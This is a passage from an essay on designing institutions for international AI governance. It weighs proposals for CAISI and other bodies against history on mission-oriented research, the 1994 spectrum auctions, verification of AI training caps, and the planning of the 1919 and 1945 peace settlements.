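The Institute for Progress's choice of CAISI is also in tension with its argument that nobody can manage the pace of AI without a state authority that other governments trust. It wants CAISI to advise on export controls, and it devotes seven recommendations to extending the American lead, on the grounds that a lead brings time and bargaining power. Even if it does, Beijing is unlikely to trust an agency that helps decide which chips China may buy. Such an agency could develop the equipment for an international agreement, but a more neutral institution would probably need to design the agreement itself.

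Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded favourably within days, writing in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options. Adopting them would require Congress to pass a budget or CAISI to publish the guidelines.

The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Size | Duration | Client | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsten: independent research institute | 14 resident scholars and 26 permanent staff in all; about $12 million a year | A decade or more, with a test after five years | No single client; regulators, legislators and companies would be its readers | Shared concepts, formal models, annual assessments, scenarios, investigations |
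| Mulgan: ARIA for social issues | £10–20 million to start | Open; the designs look decades ahead | No single client; British public bodies are the likeliest users | Designs for social institutions, with experiments and pilots |
| Harris and Deb: interim international institution | 50–60 experts; tens of millions of dollars in total | Three years, then a handover | Legislatures and regulators anywhere, and later the UN | Help with legislation, a prototype licensing system, common standards |
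| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Unspecified | Unspecified | The American government, as sponsor of an international effort | Technical and governance tools for pacing AI research |
| Institute for Progress: 23 recommendations | At least $84 million a year for CAISI; the other measures are extra | Permanent agency | Congress, the White House and federal agencies | Risk guidelines, verification technology, a verifiable data centre |

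## Whether mission-style research can solve institutional problems

The proposals for a dedicated institute or agency assume that good people with enough money and time can work out better institutions. Richard Nelson gave a reason to doubt this in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), where he asked why a country that could put people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and good schools in its poor city districts. Shortly before the launch of Apollo 11 in 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy had marched with up to 150 people to tell NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that the money spent on the space programme would be better spent on feeding the poor. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead*, Paine replied that poverty made the Apollo programme "look like child's play".

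### Conflicting interests and weak know-how

Nelson's explanation has two parts: conflicting interests and weak know-how. Apollo largely avoided conflicting interests. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, a 2021 review in Issues in Science and Technology that returns to Nelson's book, points out that Apollo threatened no powerful group in America and required only money from the public. Improving a city's schools or housing can change who pays, who lives where and which children share a classroom, so many people have a reason to resist. Apollo's engineers also had powerful technology to build on, whereas nobody had a reliable method of teaching or policing that needed only a bigger budget.

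Looking back at his book in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) held that the trouble had been less a matter of politics than of know-how: "given existing knowledge, there were no clear paths to a solution". Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) quote this passage in *Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice* to support their case against mission-oriented programmes.

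Research can supply missing knowledge, but it cannot make Washington and Beijing want the same thing. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a problem persists because of missing knowledge or conflicting interests. The American campaign to end homelessness is an example. As Henrekson and colleagues describe it, politicians agreed on the goal, spending rose a great deal and officials used methods they considered evidence-based, yet homelessness hardly changed. This suggests that the know-how was missing, but the same account says that many participants twisted the evidence to promote solutions that benefited themselves, so there was also a conflict over the means. Conflict also slows learning, because people who disagree about what success is will not agree on which experiment succeeded.

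### Why medicine improves faster than schooling

*On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) tries to explain why some kinds of know-how grow much faster than others. Nelson distinguishes physical technologies, which are recipes for doing something with materials and equipment, from social technologies, which are ways of dividing work among people and coordinating it. In a heart operation, the anaesthetist's drugs and monitors are physical technology, and the way the team divides and coordinates its work is social technology. An AI verification body would be mostly social technology, even if its inspectors used instruments.

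Nelson's central claim is that know-how grows where people can experiment, which requires being able to change one thing, see a clear result fairly soon and repeat the change somewhere else. Sailors learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins. They didn't need a theory because lime juice is a well-defined substance, and a captain could be fairly sure his crew would take it correctly. Where experiments are reliable, engineers can also do much of their work in wind tunnels and pilot plants, because the results carry over to the place of use.

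Results from experimental schools have mostly failed to carry over to other schools. Researchers could not say exactly what the successful teachers had done or which local conditions had helped, and the effects on pupils took years to appear. Nelson finds that research close to the classroom produces vague advice, such as that teachers should engage with pupils' preconceptions. Brain science produces precise findings, but they are far from practical guidance for teachers. He is equally critical of economics, which he thinks becomes precise only when economists study something much simpler than what interests them. A governance programme would also be tempted to gain precision by studying simpler problems than those it was set up to solve, and mandate drift would result if it did.

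One way to make institutional problems easier to solve is to replace social technology with physical technology. Factory owners did this when they used machines to coordinate much of the work, and engineers could then experiment with the machines. Nelson doubts that societies will always want to do this. Governments could make schools easier to standardise by drugging disruptive children and jailing the parents of truants, but most people would not accept it. A chip that blocked unlicensed training runs would similarly replace part of an inspector's judgement, and some governments would probably reject it.

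Nelson calls his explanation "very preliminary" and offers its main propositions as bets. His most interesting evidence comes from breast cancer treatments, which are physical technologies. Doctors still disputed for many years which of them worked, because trials gave no clear answer. Feedback quality therefore seems to matter more than whether a technology is physical or social. If so, a social technology with good feedback should be able to improve quickly.

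### Three rules for a technological fix

The physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the phrase "technological fix" in 1966. As Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, recounts, Weinberg thought it much easier to develop a technology than to persuade many people to behave differently, and he asked how many social problems governments could avoid by turning them into technical ones. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and Nelson gave an answer in *Nature* in 2008, which Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises. They proposed three rules:

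1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that link the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to assess its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccination satisfies all three. Prevention depends almost entirely on the vaccine itself, which is why vaccination succeeds even within America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. The results are also plain. Pielke notes that the United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in one year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. Researchers have also had more than two centuries to improve a core that began with folk wisdom. The work on messenger RNA that led to Covid vaccines was decades old when governments set up bodies such as Britain's Vaccine Taskforce.

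Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccination with teaching children to read. No teaching method contains the solution the way a vaccine does, because the result depends on the teacher, the class and the child's home. They say that no method has stayed dominant and that there is no compelling evidence that results have improved, even over a century.

The reading example is weaker than suggested. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, which Congress had requested, concluded that systematic phonics, which teaches the links between letters and sounds, helps children learn to read. Many American schools went on using other methods for years. Useful knowledge seems to have existed here, but people disagreed about adopting it, so a programme can produce good knowledge and still fail to get it adopted.

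Pielke also quotes Sarewitz and Nelson's point that a successful fix lets people keep the different values and interests that prevent other kinds of action. A parent and a doctor can agree on a vaccine while disagreeing about nearly everything else. When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz says, governments should describe research on it as a search for fundamental knowledge that can succeed only in the long term and carries a considerable risk of failure. A politician who promises a governance system in three years would be ignoring this advice, at least for the parts of the problem that do not meet the rules.

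### Wicked problems and crash programmes that start too early

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, described many of the same difficulties in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called most planning problems "wicked", in the sense of tricky, and contrasted them with tame ones such as a chess puzzle. Five of their ten properties bear directly on institutional design:

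- **There is no definitive formulation.** People describe the problem according to the solution they have in mind. Someone who wants a treaty on AI sees a race between states, while someone who wants stricter liability law sees careless companies.
- **There is no stopping rule.** Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
- **Solutions are better or worse.** They are never simply true or false, and the verdict depends partly on the judge's interests.
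- **There is no final test.** Consequences keep appearing for years.
- **Every attempt counts.** Nobody can create a treaty organisation, watch it fail and then return to the situation before it existed.

These properties come in degrees, and an institution may have both wicked and tame parts. For example, a government can amend an inspection procedure after a trial, even if it cannot easily withdraw from the treaty that set it up.

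A crash programme can also fail because people understand the problem too poorly, even when they agree on the goal. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that a state could achieve artificial general intelligence with an effort like the Manhattan Project only after theory had advanced far enough to divide the remaining work into known sub-problems that separate teams can work on at once. A problem that divides easily in this way has a large "surface area". Physicists had reached this point with the atomic bomb by 1942, but not ten years earlier. Levin and Maas think the United States would probably have had no bomb by 1935 even if it had put 40 per cent of its national income into nuclear physics, because nobody knew what to spend the money on.

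Governments have started research missions too early. Levin and Maas cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. DARPA was trying to build something like general AI with only a primitive idea of what that would require. According to Henrekson and colleagues, President Nixon's War on Cancer began in 1971 with goals that leading cancer researchers considered out of reach.

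Research on verifying a limit on AI training is fairly easy to divide among teams working at the same time, because the six methods that Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe are mostly independent. Designing the institution is harder to divide because the decisions depend on each other. The number of votes a state demands depends on the body's powers, and the powers the state will accept depend on who pays, who appoints the inspectors and how easily a member can leave. A hundred lawyers working on separate clauses would produce a text whose parts did not fit together.

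Levin and Maas's condition gives some support to Wallsten's plan for an institute that begins with concepts. Nelson also considers it a poor bet to spend heavily on improving practice where understanding is weak, but he adds that the understanding has to connect with something people can do. The history of scurvy shows that practice sometimes comes before understanding, as it could with trial inspections.

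### Mazzucato's missions and their critics

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known advocate of using missions for social goals. In *Mission Economy* (2021) she uses the Apollo programme as a model for how governments should organise work on problems such as climate change. According to Aalborg University's list of her criteria, a mission should be bold, matter widely to society, and be targeted, measurable and limited in time.

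Mazzucato discusses Nelson's argument. In a report on European research, quoted in Mechanical Dolphin's *Life After Missions*, she says societal challenges are more complex than going to the Moon and require attention to politics, regulation and feedback. Her case rests on governments' power to direct an economy. Governments can pay for research, buy early products and build infrastructure, and so create markets that companies would not create alone. A government can therefore usefully set a direction before anyone knows the solution, because the investment helps to produce one.

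This is a good argument for public investment in clean energy, where companies can try many machines and sell the ones that succeed. It applies less well to a verification body, which has no competing versions and no customers. The review in Issues in Science and Technology, which is sympathetic to her politics, says she never shows how to change the Moon model so that it works when people disagree about what the problem is. It adds that the European programmes she praises were new in 2021 and that she does not systematically analyse their results.

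Henrekson and colleagues go further and argue that missions seldom work. They give seven reasons, including that officials lack the necessary information and pursue their own interests, that lobbies take control, and that nobody counts what else the money could have bought. They cite a review of 49 missions, 33 per cent of which researchers had judged successful. The researchers who made those favourable judgements did not consider actual costs or compare the mission with other uses of the money.

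That is a serious flaw in the case for missions, but it supports the case against them less than Henrekson and colleagues suppose. A success rate of one in three would be respectable for ambitious projects if the successes were large, but nobody can judge that without cost figures. The three detailed case studies in their collection are all of missions that failed, so they show how missions go wrong but not how often. Another study they cite found that spending on the Moon landing helped the economy no more than the same amount of other government spending would have. This counts against Apollo as a way to create growth, but Apollo did achieve its goal of reaching the Moon.

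Sweden's Million Homes Programme is a useful example for AI governance. It met its measurable target of building a million homes in ten years, for a population of about eight million, but the housing shortage continued because of strict rent control and because many projects paid little attention to what residents wanted. An AI agreement that limits the size of training runs could fail in a similar way if every country stayed below the limit but better algorithms still produced dangerous capabilities.

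Several of the seven objections concern large subsidies, which distort competition and encourage companies to take risks with public money. A programme that pays a hundred people to draft procedures would mostly avoid these problems. It would still be vulnerable to what the OECD calls "mission capture", in which special interests gain control, especially if AI companies supplied both the money and the expertise.

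### The spectrum auctions of 1994

Market design, the branch of economics that writes rules for auctions and other exchanges, is the best counterexample to Nelson's pessimism about social technologies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies in the United States, used to give licences away, first after hearings and later by lottery. In 1993 Congress authorised the FCC to auction them, and the agency needed rules quickly.

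Poorly designed auction rules can fail publicly. In 1990 New Zealand sold radio frequencies in auctions where the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. There were few bidders, and one company that bid NZ$7 million paid NZ$5,000.

The main difficulty was that the value of one licence depended on who held the others. Suppose a phone company values the licences for two neighbouring regions at $10 million each alone, but $30 million together. If the FCC sells them one after the other, the company may pay $14 million for the first, hoping to win the second cheaply. If a rival then pushes the price of the second above $20 million, the company loses at least $4 million whether it buys the second licence or stops bidding.

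Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, then advisers to the phone company Pacific Bell, and Preston McAfee, who was advising another phone company, proposed selling all the licences at the same time. Bidding takes place in rounds. After each round, everyone sees the highest bid on every licence and can switch to a different one. Bidding stays open on all the licences until a round passes without a new bid on any of them. A company that wants a pair of licences can therefore follow both prices before it commits too much. This reduces the risk that it gets stuck with only one of them, but doesn't remove it.

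Under this design, every bidder would prefer to wait and watch the others bid, so Milgrom and Wilson added an activity rule. A bidder that wants the right to win ten licences late in the auction has to bid on enough licences early on, and loses part of that right if it holds back.

Economists could test the rules before the government used them. Charles Plott and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology ran small auctions with real money at stake. The experimenters assigned each participant a value for each licence, so they knew the best possible allocation and could calculate how close an auction came to it. If the best allocation was worth $100 and the auction produced one worth $95, the auction was 95 per cent efficient. Researchers could run the same auction under different rules and compare their efficiency, which is the kind of experiment Nelson thought social technologies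 lacked.

The first real auction, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide licences for paging services. It took 47 rounds over five days and raised $617 million. Five of the licences were practically identical, and each sold for $80 million, as expected when bidders can switch freely between them. A sale of 99 larger licences for mobile phones ended in March 1995 and raised about $7 billion.

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows what licences are worth to each company, so revenue alone does not prove that an auction put them in the right hands. Success was still much easier to judge than in most institutional design, for several reasons. The FCC was a client with legal authority and a deadline. The bidders cared mainly about money, so experiments could imitate their motives fairly well with small cash payments. Software enforced the rules exactly as written, much as machines replaced foremen in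 Nelson's factories. The FCC also held many auctions, so it could correct its mistakes. When some bidders used the last digits of their bids to signal which licences rivals should leave alone, the FCC restricted bids to preset amounts.

The design did worst where the goals were most political. Congress wanted small businesses to obtain licences, so in a later auction the FCC let them pay in instalments. A new company, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion for 63 licences, went bankrupt in 1998 and fought the government over them until the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 2003. Economists could have warned that cheap credit encourages reckless bids, but laboratory experiments could not determine how much efficiency Congress should give up to help small businesses.

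### Two AI tasks under the three rules

Suppose the United States and China agree to the cap on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose. The two countries would need a technical method for checking that a declared data centre complies with the cap, and voting procedures for the council that decides how to respond to violations. The three rules give quite different results for these two tasks.

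One example is a device that records traffic between chips and can distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Within a declared data centre, it largely satisfies the first rule because detecting the run solves the problem the device addresses. It fails the rule if the problem is any large run anywhere, because it cannot detect hidden chips. It also fails if the problem is dangerous AI itself, because computing power is only a proxy for that danger.

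The device does well on the second rule. If a hired team attempts 50 forbidden runs and the device catches them all, the two countries can be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than about 6 per cent of similar attempts. A state with years to prepare would probably cheat more skilfully than a hired team, so the testers would have to keep trying new tricks. False alarms also matter. If the device wrongly flags one lawful job in a thousand, a data centre that runs 10,000 jobs a month will have ten false alarms to investigate each month.

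The device partly satisfies the third rule, because chips and network equipment are standard products but a complete verification system is not. Sarewitz and Nelson's history of vaccines suggests building a crude version first and then improving it. A single verifiable data centre, as the Institute for Progress recommends, would be a sensible place to do this.

The voting rules mostly fail the first criterion. A vote to punish a violation changes nothing unless members carry it out, and that depends on their interests at the time. Some conclusions are still certain without an experiment. In a council of two, any voting rule either lets the accused state block a finding against itself or lets the accuser convict it alone. Adding one neutral member and barring the accused from voting removes this problem, but the neutral member then decides every disputed case, so the main dispute will be over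 who that member is.

They fail the second rule more clearly. If the council clears a suspected state and nothing terrible follows, the state may have been innocent, or it may have cheated and been lucky. Serious cases might come up only a few times in a decade, and governments would disagree about whether a false conviction is worse than a missed violation. On the third rule, designers can borrow many existing arrangements, including the veto in the UN Security Council and majority voting on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But none is a standard core in the way a vaccine is, because each works only as far as the members' interests allow.

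The methods of market design could still improve the voting rules somewhat. Researchers could pay experienced diplomats to play council members, give each of them secret instructions, decide without telling them who has cheated, and supply the kind of ambiguous evidence that the device produces. Because the researchers would know who had cheated, they could count wrongful findings, missed violations and deadlocks under each rule. This would reveal rules that break down even when nothing real is at stake. A rule that did well might still fail between real governments, just as methods from experimental schools failed in ordinary ones. The experiment also could not determine how much power Beijing should hand over.

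A programme with a suitable budget could therefore promise a working device by a certain date, but for voting rules it should promise only a short list of options with their known faults. It would also do better to work on the device and the rules together, because a council that receives ten false alarms a month needs different procedures from one that receives a single accusation every few years.

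## Planning the peace settlements of 1919 and 1945

During both world wars, the American government had researchers plan the peace. They worked on the kind of question that research is least able to answer, such as where a frontier should run, who should sit on a council and how its members should vote. The first group, the Inquiry, gave President Woodrow Wilson some of the wording of his Fourteen Points. It then lost arguments over frontiers at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, and the Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations. The planners of 1939–45 helped to produce the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), both of which still exist.

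### The Inquiry

In September 1917, five months after the United States entered the First World War, Wilson asked his closest adviser, Edward House, to gather a few people quietly, find out what the Allies would demand and prepare the American case. Smith explains in *The Real Colonel House* (1918) that European governments had been collecting material for more than two years and that House wanted the American delegates to match them.

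House filled the top posts with people he knew. According to Glant's *The Inquiry and the Paris Peace Conference*, a history based on the group's archives, the director, Sidney Mezes, was House's brother-in-law, and the treasurer, David Hunter Miller, practised law with House's son-in-law. The historian James Shotwell ran the research and chose a name vague enough to mean nothing to outsiders. Isaiah Bowman, who directed the American Geographical Society in New York, provided offices and took over running the group in August 1918. The State Department only nominally supervised the Inquiry, and Congress had no control over it because Wilson paid for it from his own war fund.

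The Inquiry's secretary was Walter Lippmann, a 28-year-old journalist. His circular of December 1917, *Mr. Walter Lippmann to the Division Chiefs of the Inquiry*, lists six divisions, one of which, strategy, had no head. Lippmann headed politics and government, which included international cooperation.

The Inquiry eventually had 126 official members, 17 of them mapmakers. The government had spent $240,000 on it by January 1919. Glant estimates the full cost, including the salaries that universities kept paying, at about $500,000, or $10 million today. Wilson's propaganda agency spent $6.85 million over the same period. The Inquiry collected almost 1,500 maps and about 2,000 reports, though its members wrote only a quarter of the reports. The Center for Research Libraries counts 1,019 numbered documents in the surviving set.

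Many of the scholars had to learn their subjects as they went along. Clive Day, who headed the Balkans division, had written a 640-page history of world trade with seven pages on Austria and its empire. The official expert on Italy taught English and medieval history. Robert Kerner knew Austria-Hungary best, but he was an enthusiastic Czech nationalist. One reviewer wanted "men of cooler judgement" to check his reports, but this rarely happened. The group looked for a researcher who knew Hungarian but never hired one. In May 1918, according to the State Department's *List of Papers*, Lippmann told the Secretary of War that he lacked men of sufficient genius to deal with Russia, the Balkans, Turkey and Africa.

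The Inquiry also took on work that had little to do with the war. In April 1918 the Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, suggested that it study South and Central America in case they came up at the conference. Mezes had planned to postpone this because his budget would not cover it, so Wilson provided more money. Twelve members eventually worked on Latin America, one more than on Austria-Hungary and the Balkans together.

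### From a memorandum to the Fourteen Points

On 22 December 1917, Mezes, Miller and Lippmann of the Inquiry submitted a memorandum on war aims, printed in full in the State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States 1919* (1942). In it they listed America's assets and liabilities, recommended a diplomatic offensive and drafted a public statement of peace terms. Glant calls it a myth that the Inquiry helped to make American war policy, but he relies on Mezes's 1921 claim that the staff only gathered and evaluated facts, which understates what they did in this memorandum.

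The three men wanted terms that could serve both as the basis of a just peace and as propaganda to "cause the maximum disunity in the enemy", and they chose their words accordingly. On Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871, they wrote that the wrong done that year "must be undone". But they avoided making its return an essential American aim, because America could not go on fighting for it if France accepted a compromise.

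Wilson and House worked from the memorandum in early January 1918. House noted in his diary that they began remaking the map of the world at half past ten one morning and finished two hours later. Wilson presented the Fourteen Points to Congress on 8 January, and eight of them cover subjects for which the memorandum contained draft terms. Under the seventh, Belgium was to recover in full "the sovereignty which she enjoys in common with all other free nations", a phrase from a run of seventeen consecutive words that also appears in the memorandum.

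Elsewhere Wilson changed the substance. The memorandum proposed balancing defence against nationality when drawing Italy's frontier, and nationality against economics when drawing Poland's. Wilson instead wanted "clearly recognizable lines of nationality" for Italy and "indisputably Polish populations" for Poland. His versions were simpler but harder to apply. In Paris he agreed to give Italy the Brenner frontier, which put more than 200,000 German speakers under Italian rule.

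The shared wording proves that Wilson used the Inquiry's work, but it is weaker evidence of what he would have done without it. He had strong reasons to speak anyway. As SHAFR's *Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points, 1918* explains, Russia's new Bolshevik government was negotiating with Germany, and Wilson risked being eclipsed by Lenin's programme for the postwar world. On 5 January the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had already demanded the complete restoration of Belgium. Even the fourteenth point's mutual guarantees of independence and territory drew on a treaty that Wilson's government had earlier proposed to the other American republics. Mezes had to ask Lansing for a copy of it in November 1917. Without the Inquiry, Wilson would probably still have issued a list of war aims with many of the same items, but the phrasing would have been different and he might have taken less care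 about what America was committing itself to.

Wilson received the memorandum seventeen days before the speech, when he needed to make a statement but had not settled on its wording. The group was about three months old and had finished very little of its research.

### Hungary's frontiers

The Inquiry's experts had much less success with Hungary. In early 1918 Wilson wanted the peoples of Austria-Hungary to have autonomy within the empire, so the responsible division, led by the young Yale historian Charles Seymour, studied how to turn the empire into a federation. Seymour's plan of May 1918 had six member states. That summer Wilson decided to support breaking up the empire, and the division had less than three months to draw international frontiers instead.

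In its report of October 1918, Seymour's team proposed a Hungary of 112,000 square kilometres, about 40 per cent of the old kingdom. The plan would have put nearly a quarter of all ethnic Hungarians under foreign rule, and about a third of the people in the new Czechoslovakia would have belonged to other nationalities. The team admitted that it could not find boundaries that were both just and practical. It added that many of the difficulties would disappear if the boundaries separated parts of a federation, and it asked for the data to be reconsidered on that basis, although Wilson had already ruled out a federation.

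In Paris the victors left Hungary with about 93,000 square kilometres, and about a third of the Magyars ended up outside it. France wanted Romania and Czechoslovakia to be strong allies against Germany. In the committee on Romania's claims, the Americans favoured a frontier further east, but the French and British wanted Romania to have the railway along the edge of the Hungarian plain, and the Americans gave way. Seymour and Day sat on the committees that drew these frontiers. Mezes had expected scholars to supply the facts and statesmen to make the decisions, but in Paris the scholars negotiated and were outvoted or bargained down like any other delegates.

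Glant thinks Seymour's plan for Hungary looks attractive only in hindsight, because Hungary's leaders would have rejected the American frontiers too. The Inquiry had never tried very hard to find out what they wanted. Glant also doubts that better scholars would have changed the result. He mainly blames Wilson's change of policy and the sudden end of the war, which left no time to finish the new work.

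Wilson planned to create the League first and let its experts settle the frontiers once wartime hatred had cooled. This was sensible, since nobody could yet say where the frontiers should go. But while Wilson was in America in February and March 1919, House agreed with the British and French to make a separate treaty with each defeated country, and the conference went on drawing the frontiers itself.

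The Inquiry had over a hundred researchers, but it spent most of its effort on maps and statistics and did little to design the League. In August 1918 Mezes told the staff to confine themselves to information about probable boundaries and the economic terms of the treaty. A handful of people drafted the League's charter, the Covenant. The State Department's *Proposals for a League of Nations* includes a July 1918 draft by House, Wilson's first draft, a paper by Miller and an amendment by Mezes. In Paris, Miller and a British lawyer, Cecil Hurst, combined American and British ideas into the text the conference worked from, and the delegates finished the Covenant by 14 February.

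### The Council on Foreign Relations and the State Department

Veterans of the Paris peace conference helped found the Council on Foreign Relations, a private body in New York, in 1921. When war began again in September 1939, the Council offered to study the peace for the State Department, which had few people to spare. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the work. It was already supporting the Council in 1936, according to *The North versus the Black Atlantic*. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Root Causes, Not Relief* describes how the foundation's staff began to think about its peacetime role in the same weeks that they were worrying about 110 projects in 22 European countries.

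The Council called the project the War and Peace Studies. It ran until 1945 and cost the foundation almost $350,000. More than a hundred people worked in groups on economics, armaments, territory and politics, and sent the department confidential memoranda. The Council on Foreign Relations (1946) published its own report, *The War and Peace Studies*. The Council's two vice-presidents at the time were Bowman and Allen Dulles, who had worked on Hungary's frontiers in Paris.

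In 1940 and 1941 the economists asked how large a trading area America would need if Germany kept control of Europe. Their answer, which they called the Grand Area, included the Western Hemisphere, the British Empire and much of Asia. The sociologist G. William Domhoff regards work of this kind as evidence that business leaders shaped foreign policy, and argues in *Why and How the Corporate Rich and the CFR Reshaped the Global Economy* that they steered the government towards a world economy to their liking between 1939 and 1941. The Council certainly had access to policymakers, since its president, Norman Davis, sat on the State Department's main planning committee, as did Bowman and the editor of the Council's journal. Its influence is harder to establish, because Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, had campaigned for freer trade since long before the war and hardly needed persuading.

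The State Department gradually took over the planning. In early 1941 it set up a research division under Leo Pasvolsky, an economist and Hull's special assistant. The planning committee, the Advisory Committee on Postwar Foreign Policy, first met in February 1942. That year the department also began publishing its records of the Paris conference so that officials and the public could study the 1919 settlement before the next one.

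Pasvolsky's staff probably influenced President Franklin Roosevelt most in his choice of what kind of international organisation to support. Roosevelt had talked of letting four great powers police the world, and Winston Churchill favoured regional councils. Hull and Pasvolsky wanted one worldwide organisation with an assembly, a small council, a court and a secretariat. They gave Roosevelt an outline at the end of 1943, and he approved it early in 1944. He had not yet committed to a rival design, and he needed a plan to offer the Allies.

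### Dumbarton Oaks and the veto

American, British and Soviet delegates began meeting at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, in August 1944. Chinese delegates joined the Americans and British for a second round. The Americans brought a full draft, which let them set the agenda. The UN Charter kept the draft's council of eleven states, with permanent places for the great powers, as the Security Council.

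The draft left out the hardest voting rule. All three governments agreed that each great power should be able to veto the use of force, but they disagreed on whether a great power could vote on a dispute in which it was involved. The British and Americans wanted such a power to abstain. The Soviet Union refused because it expected to be in the minority on most questions.

The conference ended without a solution. The Americans then developed a compromise that delegates had sketched in September, Roosevelt sent it to Stalin in December, and Stalin accepted it at Yalta in February 1945. Under the compromise, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but it can vote on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

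Pasvolsky's staff skilfully divided one contested question into two, at a point where the division would hold. They could not enable the Security Council to act against a great power, because no great power would have joined on those terms. At the San Francisco conference, which began in April 1945, many smaller states attacked the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, warned them that they could have the Charter with the veto or go home without a Charter, and he tore up a copy to make the point. They signed the Charter, including the veto, in June.

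### Bretton Woods

Delegates from forty-four countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 for the United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference. Its main subject was what should happen when some countries persistently import more than they export and others do the reverse. Between the wars, the deficit countries had suffered most, because they ran out of gold and had to cut spending or restrict imports, while surplus countries could accumulate gold for years without having to do anything.

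John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, represented the Treasury in Paris in 1919 and resigned in disgust at the treaty. In 1941, back at the Treasury, he began to draft a plan for an International Clearing Union, a bank for central banks with accounts in a new unit called bancor. If Britain imported $100 million more from America than it exported there, the Union would debit Britain's account by that amount and credit America's. America could spend its bancor in any member country but could not exchange it for gold. Every country would have an overdraft limit, or quota, based on its trade before the war.

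The plan put pressure on both debtor and creditor countries. In the version Britain published in April 1943, a country paid 1 per cent a year on the part of its balance above a quarter of its quota, and another 1 per cent on the part above half. A country with a quota of $1 billion and a debt or credit of $600 million would therefore pay 1 per cent of $350 million plus 1 per cent of $100 million, or $4.5 million a year.

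The other rules were stricter for debtors than for creditors. The Union could require a heavy debtor to devalue its currency, control capital movements or hand over gold. A heavy creditor only had to discuss remedies, such as raising demand at home, cutting tariffs or lending abroad, and the final decision remained its own. An early draft by Keynes was tougher on creditors, as the Union would have confiscated any credit above a country's quota at the end of the year.

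A week after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked Harry Dexter White, an economist at the American Treasury, to plan a monetary fund for the Allies. Under White's plan, members would pay gold, currency and securities into a common pool of at least $5 billion, and a country in deficit could buy the currencies it needed from the pool within set limits. A creditor could lose no more than it had paid in. But White also proposed letting the fund declare a currency scarce and ration it, and letting other countries then restrict purchases from the country that issued it. The proposal surprised the British because its obvious target was the dollar.

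| | Keynes's Clearing Union | White's fund | The IMF as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Overdrafts of about $26 billion in total | A pool of at least $5 billion | Subscriptions of $8.8 billion |
| A country in deficit | Overdraft up to its quota, on terms that tighten as the debt grows | Buys currencies from the pool within limits | Normally buys up to a quarter of its quota in a year, and pays charges that rise with the amount and time |
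| A country in surplus | Accepts bancor without a fixed limit, pays on large balances, discusses remedies | Risks only its subscription; the fund can ration a scarce currency | The same as in White's plan; the American subscription was $2.75 billion |

The United States, as the creditor, won on the main point, which was how much it could be required to lend. Under Keynes's plan, it might have had to supply goods on credit up to the sum of all other countries' overdrafts, roughly $23 billion. White's negotiators said Congress would never accept this, and they were almost certainly right. Britain was running out of reserves and would need an American loan after the war, while the United States held well over half of the world's monetary gold. Voting power in the new fund also depended on money. The United States had about 28 per cent of the votes, and it could block changes to the quotas alone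 because they needed a four-fifths majority.

Keynes still won several concessions for countries in deficit. They could keep controls on capital and, for a transitional period, restrict the exchange of their currencies for trade. They could also change their exchange rates to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that nobody defined. The Fund could not object to changes totalling 10 per cent or less of the original rate. This flexibility mattered in Britain, where many people blamed the pound's fixed gold value for the unemployment of the 1920s.

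Congress approved the compromise in July 1945, but the Fund was too small to pay for Europe's recovery. It also never used its power to ration a scarce currency, even though Europe was desperately short of dollars. From 1948 the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, far more than the liability White's side had insisted on. The main European currencies did not become convertible until the end of 1958. Keynes had been largely right about how much credit the world would need, but his plan would have required the United States, the only country that could supply it, to promise it in advance.

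### The Senate in 1919 and 1945

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so the Senate was a client of the planners in both cases. Wilson did not treat it as one, and the Inquiry reported only to him. Although his Democrats lost both houses of Congress in November 1918, he included just one Republican among the five American delegates to Paris, Henry White, a retired diplomat with no following in the party. The Republicans had a majority of 49 to 47 in the new Senate, and Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition to the treaty, chaired its foreign relations committee.

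Lodge objected mainly to Article 10 of the Covenant, under which members promised to protect each other's territory. He wanted a reservation saying that America had no such obligation unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson refused and told Democrats to vote against the treaty with Lodge's reservations. In the final vote, in March 1920, the Senate voted 49 to 35 for that version, seven votes short of the two-thirds needed. More consultation might not have brought America into the League, since Wilson could probably have won ratification by accepting the reservations.

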